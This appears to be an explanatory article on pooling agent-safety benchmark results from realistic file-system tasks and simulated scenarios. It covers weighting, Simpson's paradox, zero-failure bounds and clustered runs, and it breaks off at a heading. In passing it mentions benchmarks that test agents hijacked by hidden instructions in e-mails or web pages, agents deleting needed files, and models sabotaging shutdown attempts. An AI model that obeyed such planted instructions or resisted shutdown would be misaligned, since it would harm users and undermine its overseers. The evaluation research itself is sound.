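# Pooling evaluation results from realistic and simulated benchmark tracks

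## Benchmark tracks and ecological validity

Researchers test AI agents by setting them tasks and counting how often they succeed or do something harmful. Some of these evaluations combine two kinds of test. In a small set of realistic tasks, the agent works on real files in a real operating system. In a much larger set, a program or a language model simulates the system's responses. Judging a single average of all the results requires a few concepts from software testing and psychology.

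### Agents, runs and tracks

An AI agent is a system with a large language model at its core that can act as well as write. In the standard description, given by Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a language model reasons and plans, perception modules take in text, images and tool output, action modules run code or call outside services, and a memory carries information from one step to the next. For example, an agent asked to summarize last quarter's sales might open the spreadsheet, run a script, read the error message, fix the script and save a file. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. In an evaluation that mixes realistic and simulated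 tracks, the problems start with the conditions under which the agent is tested.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to a word problem, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In benchmarks for agents, the phenomenon is often vaguer, such as "carefulness with other people's data", and the task includes an environment that changes as the agent acts.

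A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Evaluators often repeat a task because language models behave partly at random, so the same agent may delete a file in one run and leave it alone in the next. The unsafe rate is the share of runs in which the agent does something the evaluation counts as harmful or forbidden.

A track is a part of an evaluation with its own kind of environment, tasks and scoring. For example, a hypothetical evaluation compares two models, A and B, on two tracks. One track has 40 file-system tasks, in which the agent reads and changes real files with real commands inside an isolated container (a workspace with its own files and programs, which the evaluator can delete afterwards). The other has 960 scenarios in simulated environments, where a program or a language model produces responses in place of the real system.

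Simulated tasks outnumber realistic ones this heavily because realistic environments take more work. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, makes the usual argument that real environments require substantial engineering to build and maintain, and that existing ones cover little beyond web browsing, code editing, desktop operations and a few programming interfaces. It instead uses a language model to generate the tools' responses, which lets it cover 100 scenarios in 65 specialised domains. Simulation can also save time. For ToolEmu, the safety benchmark that pioneered this method, Li and colleagues report about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in real sandboxes. Evaluators therefore have good reason to use simulation for breadth, and to add a few realistic tasks if they also want some assurance that the results apply to real use.

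### What ecological validity means

The realistic tasks add ecological validity, the usual term for how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. The target setting is the real use that the evaluators want to make a claim about, such as office staff letting an agent reorganise a shared drive.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity" in the mid-twentieth century, used it differently, for the correlation between a cue that an organism can perceive and the state of the world that the cue indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an observer who guesses another person's age from cues such as hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. Each cue correlates with actual age to some degree, and that correlation is its ecological validity. A low value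 is not a defect in an experiment, because many useful cues are weak. Brunswik objected that laboratory experiments distorted these correlations. Experimenters would always place a rat's food behind the black door rather than the white one, so colour predicted food perfectly, whereas most cues in a natural environment are only partly reliable.

Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, credits Martin Orne with adapting the term to its present use, the generalization of experimental findings to the world outside the laboratory. Kihlstrom accepts both Orne's use and Brunswik's, because the ecological validity of the cues in an experiment determines that of the experiment itself. By contrast, Holleman et al. (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, call the modern concept ill-formed and object that researchers use it to dismiss experiments without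 defining it or giving any criteria. Researchers do mix the two meanings in practice. For example, Hentona et al. (2024), in *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset*, define ecological validity as Brunswik's correlation and then, in the next sentence, as the extent to which results apply to real-world scenarios.

The present sense is the useful one for agent evaluations, but Brunswik's worry still applies. If every disposable file in a test folder has "old" or "tmp" in its name, the file name works like the black door, and an agent that deletes by name gets a perfect score. On a real shared drive, `budget_old.xlsx` may be the only copy of last year's accounts. Judging whether a test resembles real use therefore includes checking whether its cues are about as reliable as those in real use.

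Brunswik's own remedy, representative design, was to state the situations a researcher wants to generalize to and then sample from them. "The real world" does not count as such a statement, because it covers everything. "Realistic file tasks" does not name a target setting either, but "an agent with write access to a small firm's shared drive, instructed by staff without technical training" does. How much realism a test needs, and what kind, also depends on the question. According to the longer critique, the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner held that an unfamiliar laboratory room can suit a study of how children react to a strange situation but may be a poor place to study how they behave at home.

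Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the property a benchmark is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as one aspect of it. A test can have a realistic environment and still measure the wrong property. For example, an agent that refuses every request will never delete a needed file, so its unsafe rate will be zero on both real and simulated files, but that rate is not evidence that the agent is careful.

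External validity concerns whether a result holds for people, tasks and situations other than those studied. Writers often use the term interchangeably with ecological validity, but a track can have one without the other. For example, a track that copies every folder of one firm's shared drive might produce a result that doesn't hold in a hospital's records system. A quite artificial test might produce a ranking of models that holds nearly everywhere. Resemblance to a real setting is a reason to expect that a result will hold in another setting, but checking whether it does requires data from that other setting.

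Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks for at least some of their items, including 28.5% that used only constructed tasks. Only 53.4% presented any evidence for their construct validity. Most of today's agent benchmarks are newer than that sample, so the review is better evidence about the field in general than about any particular agent benchmark.

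### Five levels of environment fidelity

Environment fidelity is how closely the test environment behaves like the real system. It is one part of ecological validity and probably the easiest to classify. Li and colleagues sort 40 agent safety benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, into five levels of fidelity.

| Level | What responds to the agent | Example | Benchmarks, of 40 |
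|---|---|---|---|
| Static logs | Nothing: there are only records of earlier interactions | R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises risks in such records | 0 |
| Language-model emulation | A language model that writes the tools' responses | ToolEmu | 1 |
| Sandboxed tools | Real or structured tool interfaces in an isolated environment | AgentHarm, which makes harmful requests and supplies 104 synthetic tools | 34 |
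| Containers with real tools | Actual programs, shut off from the outside | OpenAgentSafety, with a real shell, browser and messaging | 4 |
| Live systems | Working websites and services | WASP, which tests web agents against hidden malicious instructions | 1 |

The survey's figure for static logs is zero because Li and colleagues put resources with no acting agent, such as R-Judge, in a separate group of five adjacent works.

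The 34 benchmarks vary widely, from AgentHarm's invented tools to text-based games, household simulators for robots and emulated Android phones. Li and colleagues count AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in e-mails and documents can hijack an agent, among the four containerized benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same paper they list its environment as a tool-use simulation. They concede that a few benchmarks sit near a boundary, and they publish every coding so that others can check. Moving AgentDojo down a level would change the counts from 34 and 4 to 35 and 3. Either way, at most 5 of the 40 benchmarks give the agent real tools in a container or on a live system.

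A file-system task sits at the container level. Simulated environments include those emulated by a language model and the many sandboxes in which an ordinary program imitates the tools. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, uses a coarser scheme that separates static from interactive tests and divides the interactive ones into simulated and real-world. This is enough for labelling a track, but it doesn't distinguish simulations in which a language model makes up the tool responses from those in which a program follows fixed rules.

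### One task at two levels

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a project folder without deleting anything that is still needed.

At the container level, the evaluator copies a folder of perhaps 200 files into a container. This size is plausible, since *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, has a median of 188 files in its starting environment. The agent receives the request and a command line. It lists the files and finds two versions of a spreadsheet, some exported charts and a file called `rates_old.csv`. If it searches the scripts for that name, it can discover that the monthly report loads the file, but it can also skip the search. If it issues the delete command, the file is gone. After the run, a script checks whether the needed files are still on the disk with their contents unchanged, whether the monthly report still runs, and whether the duplicates are gone.

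A command can also change real files in ways that its text does not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which proposes a safer file system for agents, describes 11 tasks in which a routine command has hidden destructive effects, such as deleting source files or overwriting configuration. In the harder tasks, the cause is inside a compiled program or a Makefile (a file of build instructions). Without the proposed file system, no agent reliably prevented the damage, and Gemini failed 9 of the 11 tasks.

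At the level of language-model emulation, the agent receives the same request and descriptions of a few tools (list files, read a file, delete a file), but the folder does not exist. When the agent calls the listing tool, a language model reads the scenario and writes a plausible list of files. When the agent deletes `rates_old.csv`, the model writes a message that the deletion succeeded. The monthly report needs the file only if the scenario mentions this or the model makes it up when the agent opens the script. Because there is no disk to inspect afterwards, a second language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent behaved safely.

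The two versions can score identical behaviour differently. Suppose an agent deletes `rates_old.csv` without checking first, in a folder where nothing uses it. The agent passes the disk check, but a judge who reads the transcript may well mark the deletion as reckless. If an agent runs a build command with a hidden step that deletes source files, the disk check catches the missing files, but in the emulated version anyone would notice the damage only if the model had included it in the simulated output. A difference in scores between two tracks may therefore come from the scoring as much as from the environment.

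Simulated benchmarks do not always need a judge, though. In AppWorld, agents write code against nine simulated everyday apps. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) notes that AppWorld keeps its state in app databases and exposes no collection of files to the agent. AppWorld still scores outcomes with unit tests, which, according to *ShellBench*, also fail an agent for changes that nobody requested.

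### Why fidelity is not enough

A task can be artificial even when it runs in a real shell. Suppose an agent is asked to tidy up a container holding six text files, three named `keep` and three named `delete`. Every command works as it would on an office computer, but the task doesn't resemble real office work. An emulated scenario written by an experienced bookkeeper, with the muddle and half-finished instructions of an actual month-end, might be closer to the target setting even though it has no files.

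The psychologist Mark Schmuckler divided ecological validity into three parts: the nature of the stimuli, the nature of the task or response, and the nature of the research context. For an agent, the stimuli are the files and messages it encounters, the task is the request together with the actions open to it, and the context is the environment. Running the agent in a container makes the context more realistic, but it does not make a contrived request or a hastily filled folder any more realistic.

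A test on a live system can still be invalid. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, 4.7% of those it examined, to broken tasks. Some were AssistantBench tasks on the open web, where the agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). Those failures were no evidence about the agents' ability. The paper adds that a valid task must also exercise the workflow that the profession actually uses. Checking that requires someone who knows the work, which is one more reason why good realistic tasks are scarce.

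### Pooled scores and macro-averages

Evaluators commonly combine results from several tracks into one number in two ways. A pooled score is the total number of failures across all tracks divided by the total number of runs. A macro-average is the unweighted mean of the track scores, so each track counts equally regardless of its size.

Pooling weights each track by its number of runs, so the 960 simulated scenarios almost entirely determine the result for models A and B. The macro-average gives the 40 file-system tasks the same total weight as the 960 scenarios. Neither weighting is based on the target setting. The pooled weights depend on how many runs the evaluator had the resources to run in each track, and the macro-average weights depend on how many tracks the evaluator defined.

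When Li and colleagues tested twelve models themselves, they used a macro-average over AgentDojo's five workspaces, which include banking and travel, and planned 50 samples for each. Pooling gives the same figure as a macro-average when the groups have equal numbers of runs, but generally not when one has 40 and the other has 960.

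## How a pooled score misleads

Suppose models A and B have each attempted every task once, with these hypothetical results:

| Unsafe runs | File-system tasks | Simulated scenarios | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 of 40 (30%) | 48 of 960 (5.0%) | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |
| Model B | 4 of 40 (10%) | 76 of 960 (7.9%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) |

Model A looks safer than model B on the pooled score, but it acted unsafely three times as often as B on real files. A small firm that wants an agent to tidy its shared drive would wrongly choose A if it read only the pooled score.

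### How much the file-system tasks count

The pooled rate is a weighted average of the two track rates:

pooled rate = w × file-system rate + (1 − w) × simulated rate

Here w is the file-system track's share of all runs, which is 40/1,000, or 0.04. For model A, the formula gives 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 5% = 1.2% + 4.8% = 6.0%.

Because w is so small, doubling A's file-system rate to 60% would raise its pooled rate only to 7.2%, and A would still look safer than B. A could fail 31 of the 40 file-system tasks and still have fewer unsafe runs than B, 79 to 80. Raising the simulated rate by one percentage point changes the pooled rate as much as raising the file-system rate by 24 points.

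The ranking also depends on how many file-system tasks the evaluator built. With 140 of them and the same failure rates, A would have 42 + 48 = 90 unsafe runs and B would have 14 + 76 = 90, a tie. With more than 140, B would rank as safer. Repeating the existing file-system tasks can also reverse the ranking. Running each of the original 40 five times, at the same failure rates, gives A 108 unsafe runs out of 1,160 (9.3%) and B 96 (8.3%).

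*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dilution with real data from a benchmark. It tested retrievers, which search a library of agent "skills" (packaged instructions and scripts) for those that suit a request, and measured how often the top three results included a particular skill that matched the topic but violated one of the request's requirements. For four publicly released retrievers, this happened on 73.7% to 88.1% of the 411 queries derived from existing tasks, but on only 9.9% to 12% of the 774 queries built as controlled pairs. Over all 1,235 queries, including 50 of another type, the rate was 34.4% to 39.3%. A developer who relied on this pooled rate would greatly underestimate the problem on queries derived from existing tasks and overestimate it on the controlled pairs.

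Ding and colleagues report the groups separately because their queries differ in source and construction, and the controlled ones are also run against a different library. Their study covers only retrieval, so no agent acted on the conflicting skills. The dilution is milder than in the hypothetical evaluation because the queries from existing tasks make up a third of the total rather than 4%.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

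Adding simulated runs does make the pooled score more precise in the statistical sense. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives these intervals for model A:

| Results for model A | Unsafe rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 6.0% | 4.7% to 7.6% |
| File-system track | 30% | 18.1% to 45.4% |

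The pooled interval is a good measurement of how often A misbehaves in a mixture of 4% file-system tasks and 96% simulated scenarios, but nobody deploys an agent into that mixture. The firm with the shared drive needs to know how often A misbehaves on tasks much closer to those in the file-system track, and the whole pooled interval lies below the file-system interval. In a report, the pooled interval still looks like the better measurement because it is about nine times narrower.

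Running more simulated scenarios makes this worse. If the evaluator ran 9,600 of them and A's simulated rate stayed at 5%, the pooled interval would shrink to 4.7%–5.6%. The file-system interval would stay at 18.1%–45.4%, because there would still be only 40 file-system runs.

Pooling can also obscure differences between models. On real files, A's unsafe rate is 20 points higher than B's, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 37 points. In simulation, B's rate is 2.9 points higher than A's, with an interval of 0.7 to 5.1. Each track therefore gives some evidence of a difference, but in opposite directions. The two differences partly cancel in the pooled data, where B's rate is 2.0 points higher, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, which includes zero. These intervals treat all the runs as independent and use the ordinary formula for a difference between two proportions.

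The file-system result is not strong evidence either. Forty tasks are too few to distinguish a true gap of 3 points from a true gap of 37 points, and the two would have very different consequences for the firm. A is probably worse on real files, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the pooled interval hides that uncertainty without reducing it.

Statisticians who combine studies often weight each one by its precision, but that would not help here because the simulated track is more precise. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) rejects precision weighting for a similar reason: larger simulated samples would dominate the benchmark score (see its appendix on aggregation).

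### Safer on both tracks and worse overall

Models A and B are each safer on one track, so each ranks first under some choice of weights. Pooling can also rank a model below one that is less safe on *both* tracks. Two more hypothetical models, C and D, have 1,000 runs each but different mixes of tracks.

| Unsafe runs | File-system tasks | Simulated scenarios | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 12 of 40 (30%) | 48 of 960 (5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |
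| Model D | 50 of 200 (25%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |

D has a lower unsafe rate than C both on real files and in simulation, yet its pooled rate is higher. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens here because D did 20% of its runs on the harder track, while C did only 4%.

With C's weights, D's lower rates would give a pooled score of 0.04 × 25% + 0.96 × 4% = 4.8%, which is better than C's 6.0%. D appears worse only because of its different mix of tracks, which raises w from 0.04 to 0.20 and adds 3.4 points, bringing its pooled score to 8.2%.

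This reversal is impossible if both models have the same w. The difference between their pooled scores is then w times the difference on files plus (1 − w) times the difference in simulation, and if D scores lower on both tracks, both terms favour D. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agent leaderboards, states the general condition that differences in difficulty cancel out of a comparison only when the models share the same conditions and weights. Using the same w for A and B does not fix their comparison, because each model is safer than the other on one of the tracks.

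An evaluator can easily produce unequal mixes by accident, for example by enlarging a track between versions of a benchmark. Suppose C is last year's model, tested when the benchmark had 40 file-system tasks, and D is its successor, tested after the evaluator had expanded that track to 200 tasks and cut the simulated one to 800. D does better than C on both tracks, but its pooled rate is worse. Adding simulated scenarios can instead make a model look better. If the evaluator added 1,000 of them to the original benchmark and C behaved exactly as before, its pooled rate would fall from 6.0% to 5.5%.

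Failed runs can also make a pooled score misleading. Containers can crash or run out of time, so a slow model may lose many file-system runs and few simulated ones. Dropping the lost runs lowers the file-system track's weight for that model only. It may also bias the file-system rate itself by excluding some of the worst results, since an agent that deletes something essential can crash the container before the scoring script runs.

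*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding improved its work. A $25 limit on one cloud service led the researchers to drop a control condition, and only 105 of the 129 tasks were valid. Most of the excluded tasks came from a single code repository, where they produced errors before the agent made any changes. The researchers compared the agent with and without the reminder on the same tasks, so the exclusions could not give the two conditions different mixes of tasks. Comparing two models only on the tasks that both completed also keeps the mix the same, though those tasks may no longer represent the original set.

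Public leaderboards have this problem on a larger scale. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues analysed cover 54 models on nine benchmarks, which range from 33 to 307 tasks, but only nine models appear on every benchmark. Pooling all of each model's results would therefore compare models on quite different sets of tasks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) studies the same problem for benchmarks with explicit weights, where each missing score changes the weights of the model's remaining scores.

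Writers sometimes use "Simpson's paradox" more loosely, for any average that conceals a bad result. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to show less gender bias and then tested them for other biases. Half of the test questions were ambiguous, so the right answer was "unknown", and the other half gave enough information to answer. Averaged over both halves, accuracy improved on every attribute for every model, but on the ambiguous questions alone, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three.

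Paraschou and colleagues link this to Simpson's paradox, but the questions had the same even mix before and after training. The gains on the clear questions outweighed the losses on the ambiguous ones. The pooled score masks A's failures on real files in the same way, and equalising the mix would not fix that. The evaluator therefore has to look at each track's rate to detect masking, and at how many runs each model completed on each track to detect a Simpson's reversal.

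### Zero failures

Pooling is perhaps most tempting when an agent has no failures. If it behaves safely in all 40 file-system runs and all 960 simulated ones, reporting no unsafe actions in 1,000 runs sounds far better than reporting none in 40.

An agent with a clean record can still have a true unsafe rate above zero. If that rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 7.2% for 40 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of runs, giving 7.5% and 0.3%. An agent that did something unsafe in one file-system job out of 14 would have about a 5% chance of passing all 40 tasks.

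The 0.3% bound applies only to the mixture. By the weighting formula, an agent that is unsafe on 7.5% of file-system tasks and never in simulation has a pooled rate of 0.04 × 7.5% = 0.3%. The pooled bound therefore allows roughly the same file-system rate as the 40 file-system runs do on their own, so the 960 clean simulations add almost no information about how the agent handles real files.

The simulated results could add something if there were independent evidence that the simulated rate tracks the file-system rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about any test and the use it is supposed to represent. The situations in which a model does harm may be almost absent from the test but common in use, so even a test that finds no harm puts no limit on the rate of harm in use without an assumption that connects the two.

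By the formula above, showing that the file-system rate is below 1% takes 299 clean, independent file-system runs, and Kaur puts the number for 0.1% at about 3,000. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate networks, therefore plans a few hundred runs for each condition meant to support a claim that the damage rate is below 1%. It also calculates intervals with Wilson's or a similar method, because the textbook formula is unreliable near zero. For 0 failures in 40 runs, that formula gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean the agent is certain never to fail.

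### Runs that are not independent

The intervals and bounds so far treat every run as independent evidence. That is often wrong for large simulated tracks, because their scenarios are rarely all written from scratch. Suppose the evaluator made the 960 scenarios by writing 96 templates and having a language model produce 10 variants of each, changing the names, file types and sums of money. If A behaves unsafely in one variant of a template in which a hurried manager asks for a clean-up, it will probably do the same in several others, so the tenth variant adds much less information than the first.

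The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the results within a template are. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The variants of a template are as informative as unrelated scenarios when ρ = 0, but when ρ = 1 they always give the same result, so nine of the ten add no information.

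Survey statisticians use this correlation to calculate the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group. With 10 variants per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Dividing 960 by 3.7 gives about 259 effective runs, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. A's simulated rate of 5% then has a 95% interval of roughly 2.9% to 8.4%, compared with 3.8% to 6.6% if all 960 runs are treated as independent.

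Extra variants soon add little information. Doubling them to 20 per template would give 1,920 runs but only about 287 effective ones, and the 96 templates could never yield more than 320 effective runs, however many variants each had. The pooled score would still count every new run in full, so the weight of the 40 file-system tasks would fall from 4% to 2%.

Grouping also weakens the evidence from runs that were all safe. In the extreme case where all variants of a template behave alike, 960 safe simulated runs provide only as much evidence as 96 independent ones, and the upper bound on the simulated rate rises from 0.3% to 3.1%.

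A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, although published values vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied errors in the notes that an agent writes to itself. It ran ten trials on each of 36 facts and found a correlation of 0.077, which gives a design effect of 1.69.

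*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the standard reference for evaluators, reports the same effect in ordinary question sets. The standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, grows with the square root of the design effect. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the standard error that allowed for grouping was about three times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The closest match to the template example is MGSM, a set of mathematics problems that each appear in several languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from the results, because the number of variants doesn't determine it.

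Repeated runs of one task form a group in the same way. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, gave each model 225 short stories 30 times each, at a setting that makes the answers nearly identical. Counting the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a language model judged each item ten times. On one test set, those ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt.

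Running a task several times shows how consistently an agent behaves on it. Miller separates the uncertainty in an average score into two parts: chance variation in a model's answers to the same question, and differences between the questions in the test. Repeats reduce only the chance variation. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each one four times halves the total variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For the file-system track, running 40 tasks five times each gives a better estimate of how the agent behaves on those tasks, but much less information about the thousands of other jobs people might give it on a shared drive.

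Evaluators can also lose track of what they are counting. Kaur examines a figure from the model card for Claude 2, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The card reports that on four of 328 prompts, the model gave at least one response that a judge considered more harmful than a fixed refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

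The design effect applies to a single model's rate, and evaluators should not use it unchanged to compare two models. When models A and B face the same scenarios, a difficult template tends to raise both their unsafe rates, and this shared difficulty largely cancels out in the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* points out that the usual correction would then go in the wrong direction. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models on each question and calculating the uncertainty from those differences, allowing for any remaining grouping.

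### Published rankings under different mixes

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of how far rankings of language models depend on what a benchmark contains. The researchers labelled 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other attributes, then used them to build test sets of 1,000 questions each for 15 openly available models. They drew the questions in four ways: at random, by sampling within subject categories, and in the subject proportions of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated the procedure 100 times.

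Changing the mix moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. In English, a model's ranks shifted by a statistically significant amount in 53.3% of comparisons between two sampling methods. With 100 repetitions, even a small shift can be significant, so that percentage doesn't mean the shifts were large. The results by subject are easier to interpret. The order of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions on art and sports. On a test built for a legal chatbot, the model that ranked second on the general mix ranked first.

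Other studies find that changing the mix usually affects individual places in a ranking more than the ranking as a whole. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on the half of each benchmark's questions that least favoured particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen, while keeping the balance of topics and difficulty the same. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. But among pairs that started within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% reversed in four of the five benchmarks. Random halves of the same size reversed far fewer of these close pairs. In the fifth benchmark, about a third of close pairs reversed whichever half the researchers used.

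First place can depend just as much on how the scores are pooled. In *BenchScope* (2026), removing one of six benchmarks left the overall ranking almost unchanged, but the leading model dropped to fourth. When the researchers drew the six weights at random, the leader changed in 38% of trials. In *AcuityBench* (2026), however, which tests whether models recognise how urgent a medical case is, the best and worst models kept their positions when one source of cases was left out, although some other models moved by up to five places and scores changed by up to 13.5 points.

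Sometimes the groups inside an average disagree so strongly that no single ranking fits them all. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes from the Arena website, where people compare answers from two models. Grok-4 was among the top five of 52 models in the combined ranking but last in a ranking based only on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of that gap may be noise, since a ranking for one language family uses far fewer votes.

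These studies varied subjects, sources, languages or individual questions, not whether environments were realistic or simulated, so they cannot show how often adding file-system tasks would change a ranking of agents. In the example of models A and B, they do suggest that a different mix of tasks could plausibly reverse a two-point lead in the pooled score, whereas a lead of 20 or 30 points probably would not depend on the mix unless the models' relative performance differed greatly between tracks.

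Pooling can, however, make a ranking more reliable. For a ranking across many kinds of agent task, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of using one, raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each benchmark favours some models for reasons specific to it, and these effects partly average out across benchmarks. Adding any number of similar tasks to a single benchmark would raise its reliability by at most about 0.10. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and adding tasks does not reduce it.

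That estimate assumes that each benchmark contributes the same number of tasks and that the claim is about agent work in general. The evaluation of A and B has 24 times as many simulated scenarios as file-system tasks, so the effects specific to each benchmark barely average out. The firm also needs to know which model is less likely to delete its accounts, rather than how the models rank in general.

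## What simulated environments gain and give up

The 960 simulated scenarios that dominate the pooled scores for models A and B are good evidence on some questions, including a few that 40 file-system tasks cannot answer. Their strengths and weaknesses both come from how a simulator produces its replies.

### How a simulator answers an action

An agent uses a tool by writing a short structured message that names the tool and gives its arguments, such as `update_task` with a task number and a new status. On a real system, the software behind the tool carries out the request and returns a result. A simulated environment replaces that software with a program that stores state or with a language model.

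*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds test environments for OpenClaw and similar command-line assistants, using mock services that imitate e-mail, calendars, to-do lists and other office software. Each service is a typical program with stored state. Before a run, it loads a small database, such as seven to-do items with different priorities. When the agent marks an item as completed, the service updates the database, logs the call and returns a confirmation. If the agent then lists its items, the service reads the same database, so the item appears as completed. The scoring script later reads the log, so an agent gets no credit for an e-mail that it only claims to have sent.

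*NetArena* (2025) applies the same design to data-centre networks. It stores the network's equipment and connections as a graph, which the agent changes by writing Python code. The evaluator runs this code and a reference solution, then compares the results. A checker also tests whether the agent's new graph still satisfies rules about hierarchy, bandwidth and switch ports.

A language model can do the same job without a database. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), the model receives a prompt containing the session so far, the agent's latest call, the list of tools and the user's intent. The model is instructed to check that the call is readable, the tool exists, and the arguments are complete and plausible. If a check fails, it writes an error message. Otherwise, it makes up a realistic result with concrete data. It also rates how well the call served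 the user, as −1, 0 or 1.

With this method, the session text is the only record of the simulated world. If the model invents 12 file names when the agent lists a folder, those files persist only as long as the model's later replies are consistent with them. A file has no contents until the agent opens it. The same limit applies to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which simulates a command line and file system. Its grading instructions state that the simulator has no access to the real environment and has only the information that the session has shown or created.

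A program with stored state keeps track of everything it models, but it can respond only to the calls its author prepared for. A language model can respond to almost any call, including an obscure command with unusual options, but its responses may contradict each other.

### What simulation gains

Simulated scenarios are cheap to make and run. ClawEnvKit generated 1,040 environments for $80 in language-model fees. It estimates that testing an agent on all of them costs $20 to $50 with Claude Haiku, a small model, and $100 to $300 with the larger Claude Opus. All of its experiments ran on a single Mac. Simulations in which a language model emulates the tools are even easier to extend, because a new tool needs only a description.

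Evaluators can also give a simulated agent tools that nobody would connect to a real system. PropensityBench, one of the benchmarks in the survey by Li and colleagues, covers dangerous actions in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, with 6,648 tools across 5,874 scenarios. Another benchmark in the survey used more than 100,000 trials to test whether models sabotage attempts to shut them down. Simulation also lets evaluators test rare situations without waiting for them to happen. They can write a scenario in an afternoon in which a firm's payroll file disappears an hour before payday, an event that might otherwise take years to occur.

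An agent's mistakes can do damage in ordinary office work too. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea therefore used mostly local mock servers in a 2026 joint evaluation, which Baek, Noh and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The mock servers kept the agents from taking irreversible actions in the outside world and let the evaluators set timestamps to fit each scenario. Some services were too hard to reproduce, so for Slack, a workplace messaging service, the evaluators connected the agents to a real workspace.

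Simulation can also make tests more repeatable. A program with stored state can start every run from the same database, whereas a live website may change between tests of different models. Keeping simulated tests repeatable still takes some care. ClawEnvKit's mock services return errors or delays on 25% of requests to test how agents recover, and the researchers did not fix the random seed, so two runs of one task can encounter different errors. When a language model writes the replies, two agents that begin the same scenario with different commands may end up with different files.

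Separate teams can also get different results from the same scenario. Baek and colleagues report that the institutes in Singapore and Korea built their test systems independently and each ran the same model 60 times on the same six scenarios. The model met every correctness criterion in 35 of Singapore's runs and 21 of Korea's. A simulated result is therefore most repeatable when other researchers can rerun the same code.

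### ToolEmu and its 31.2%

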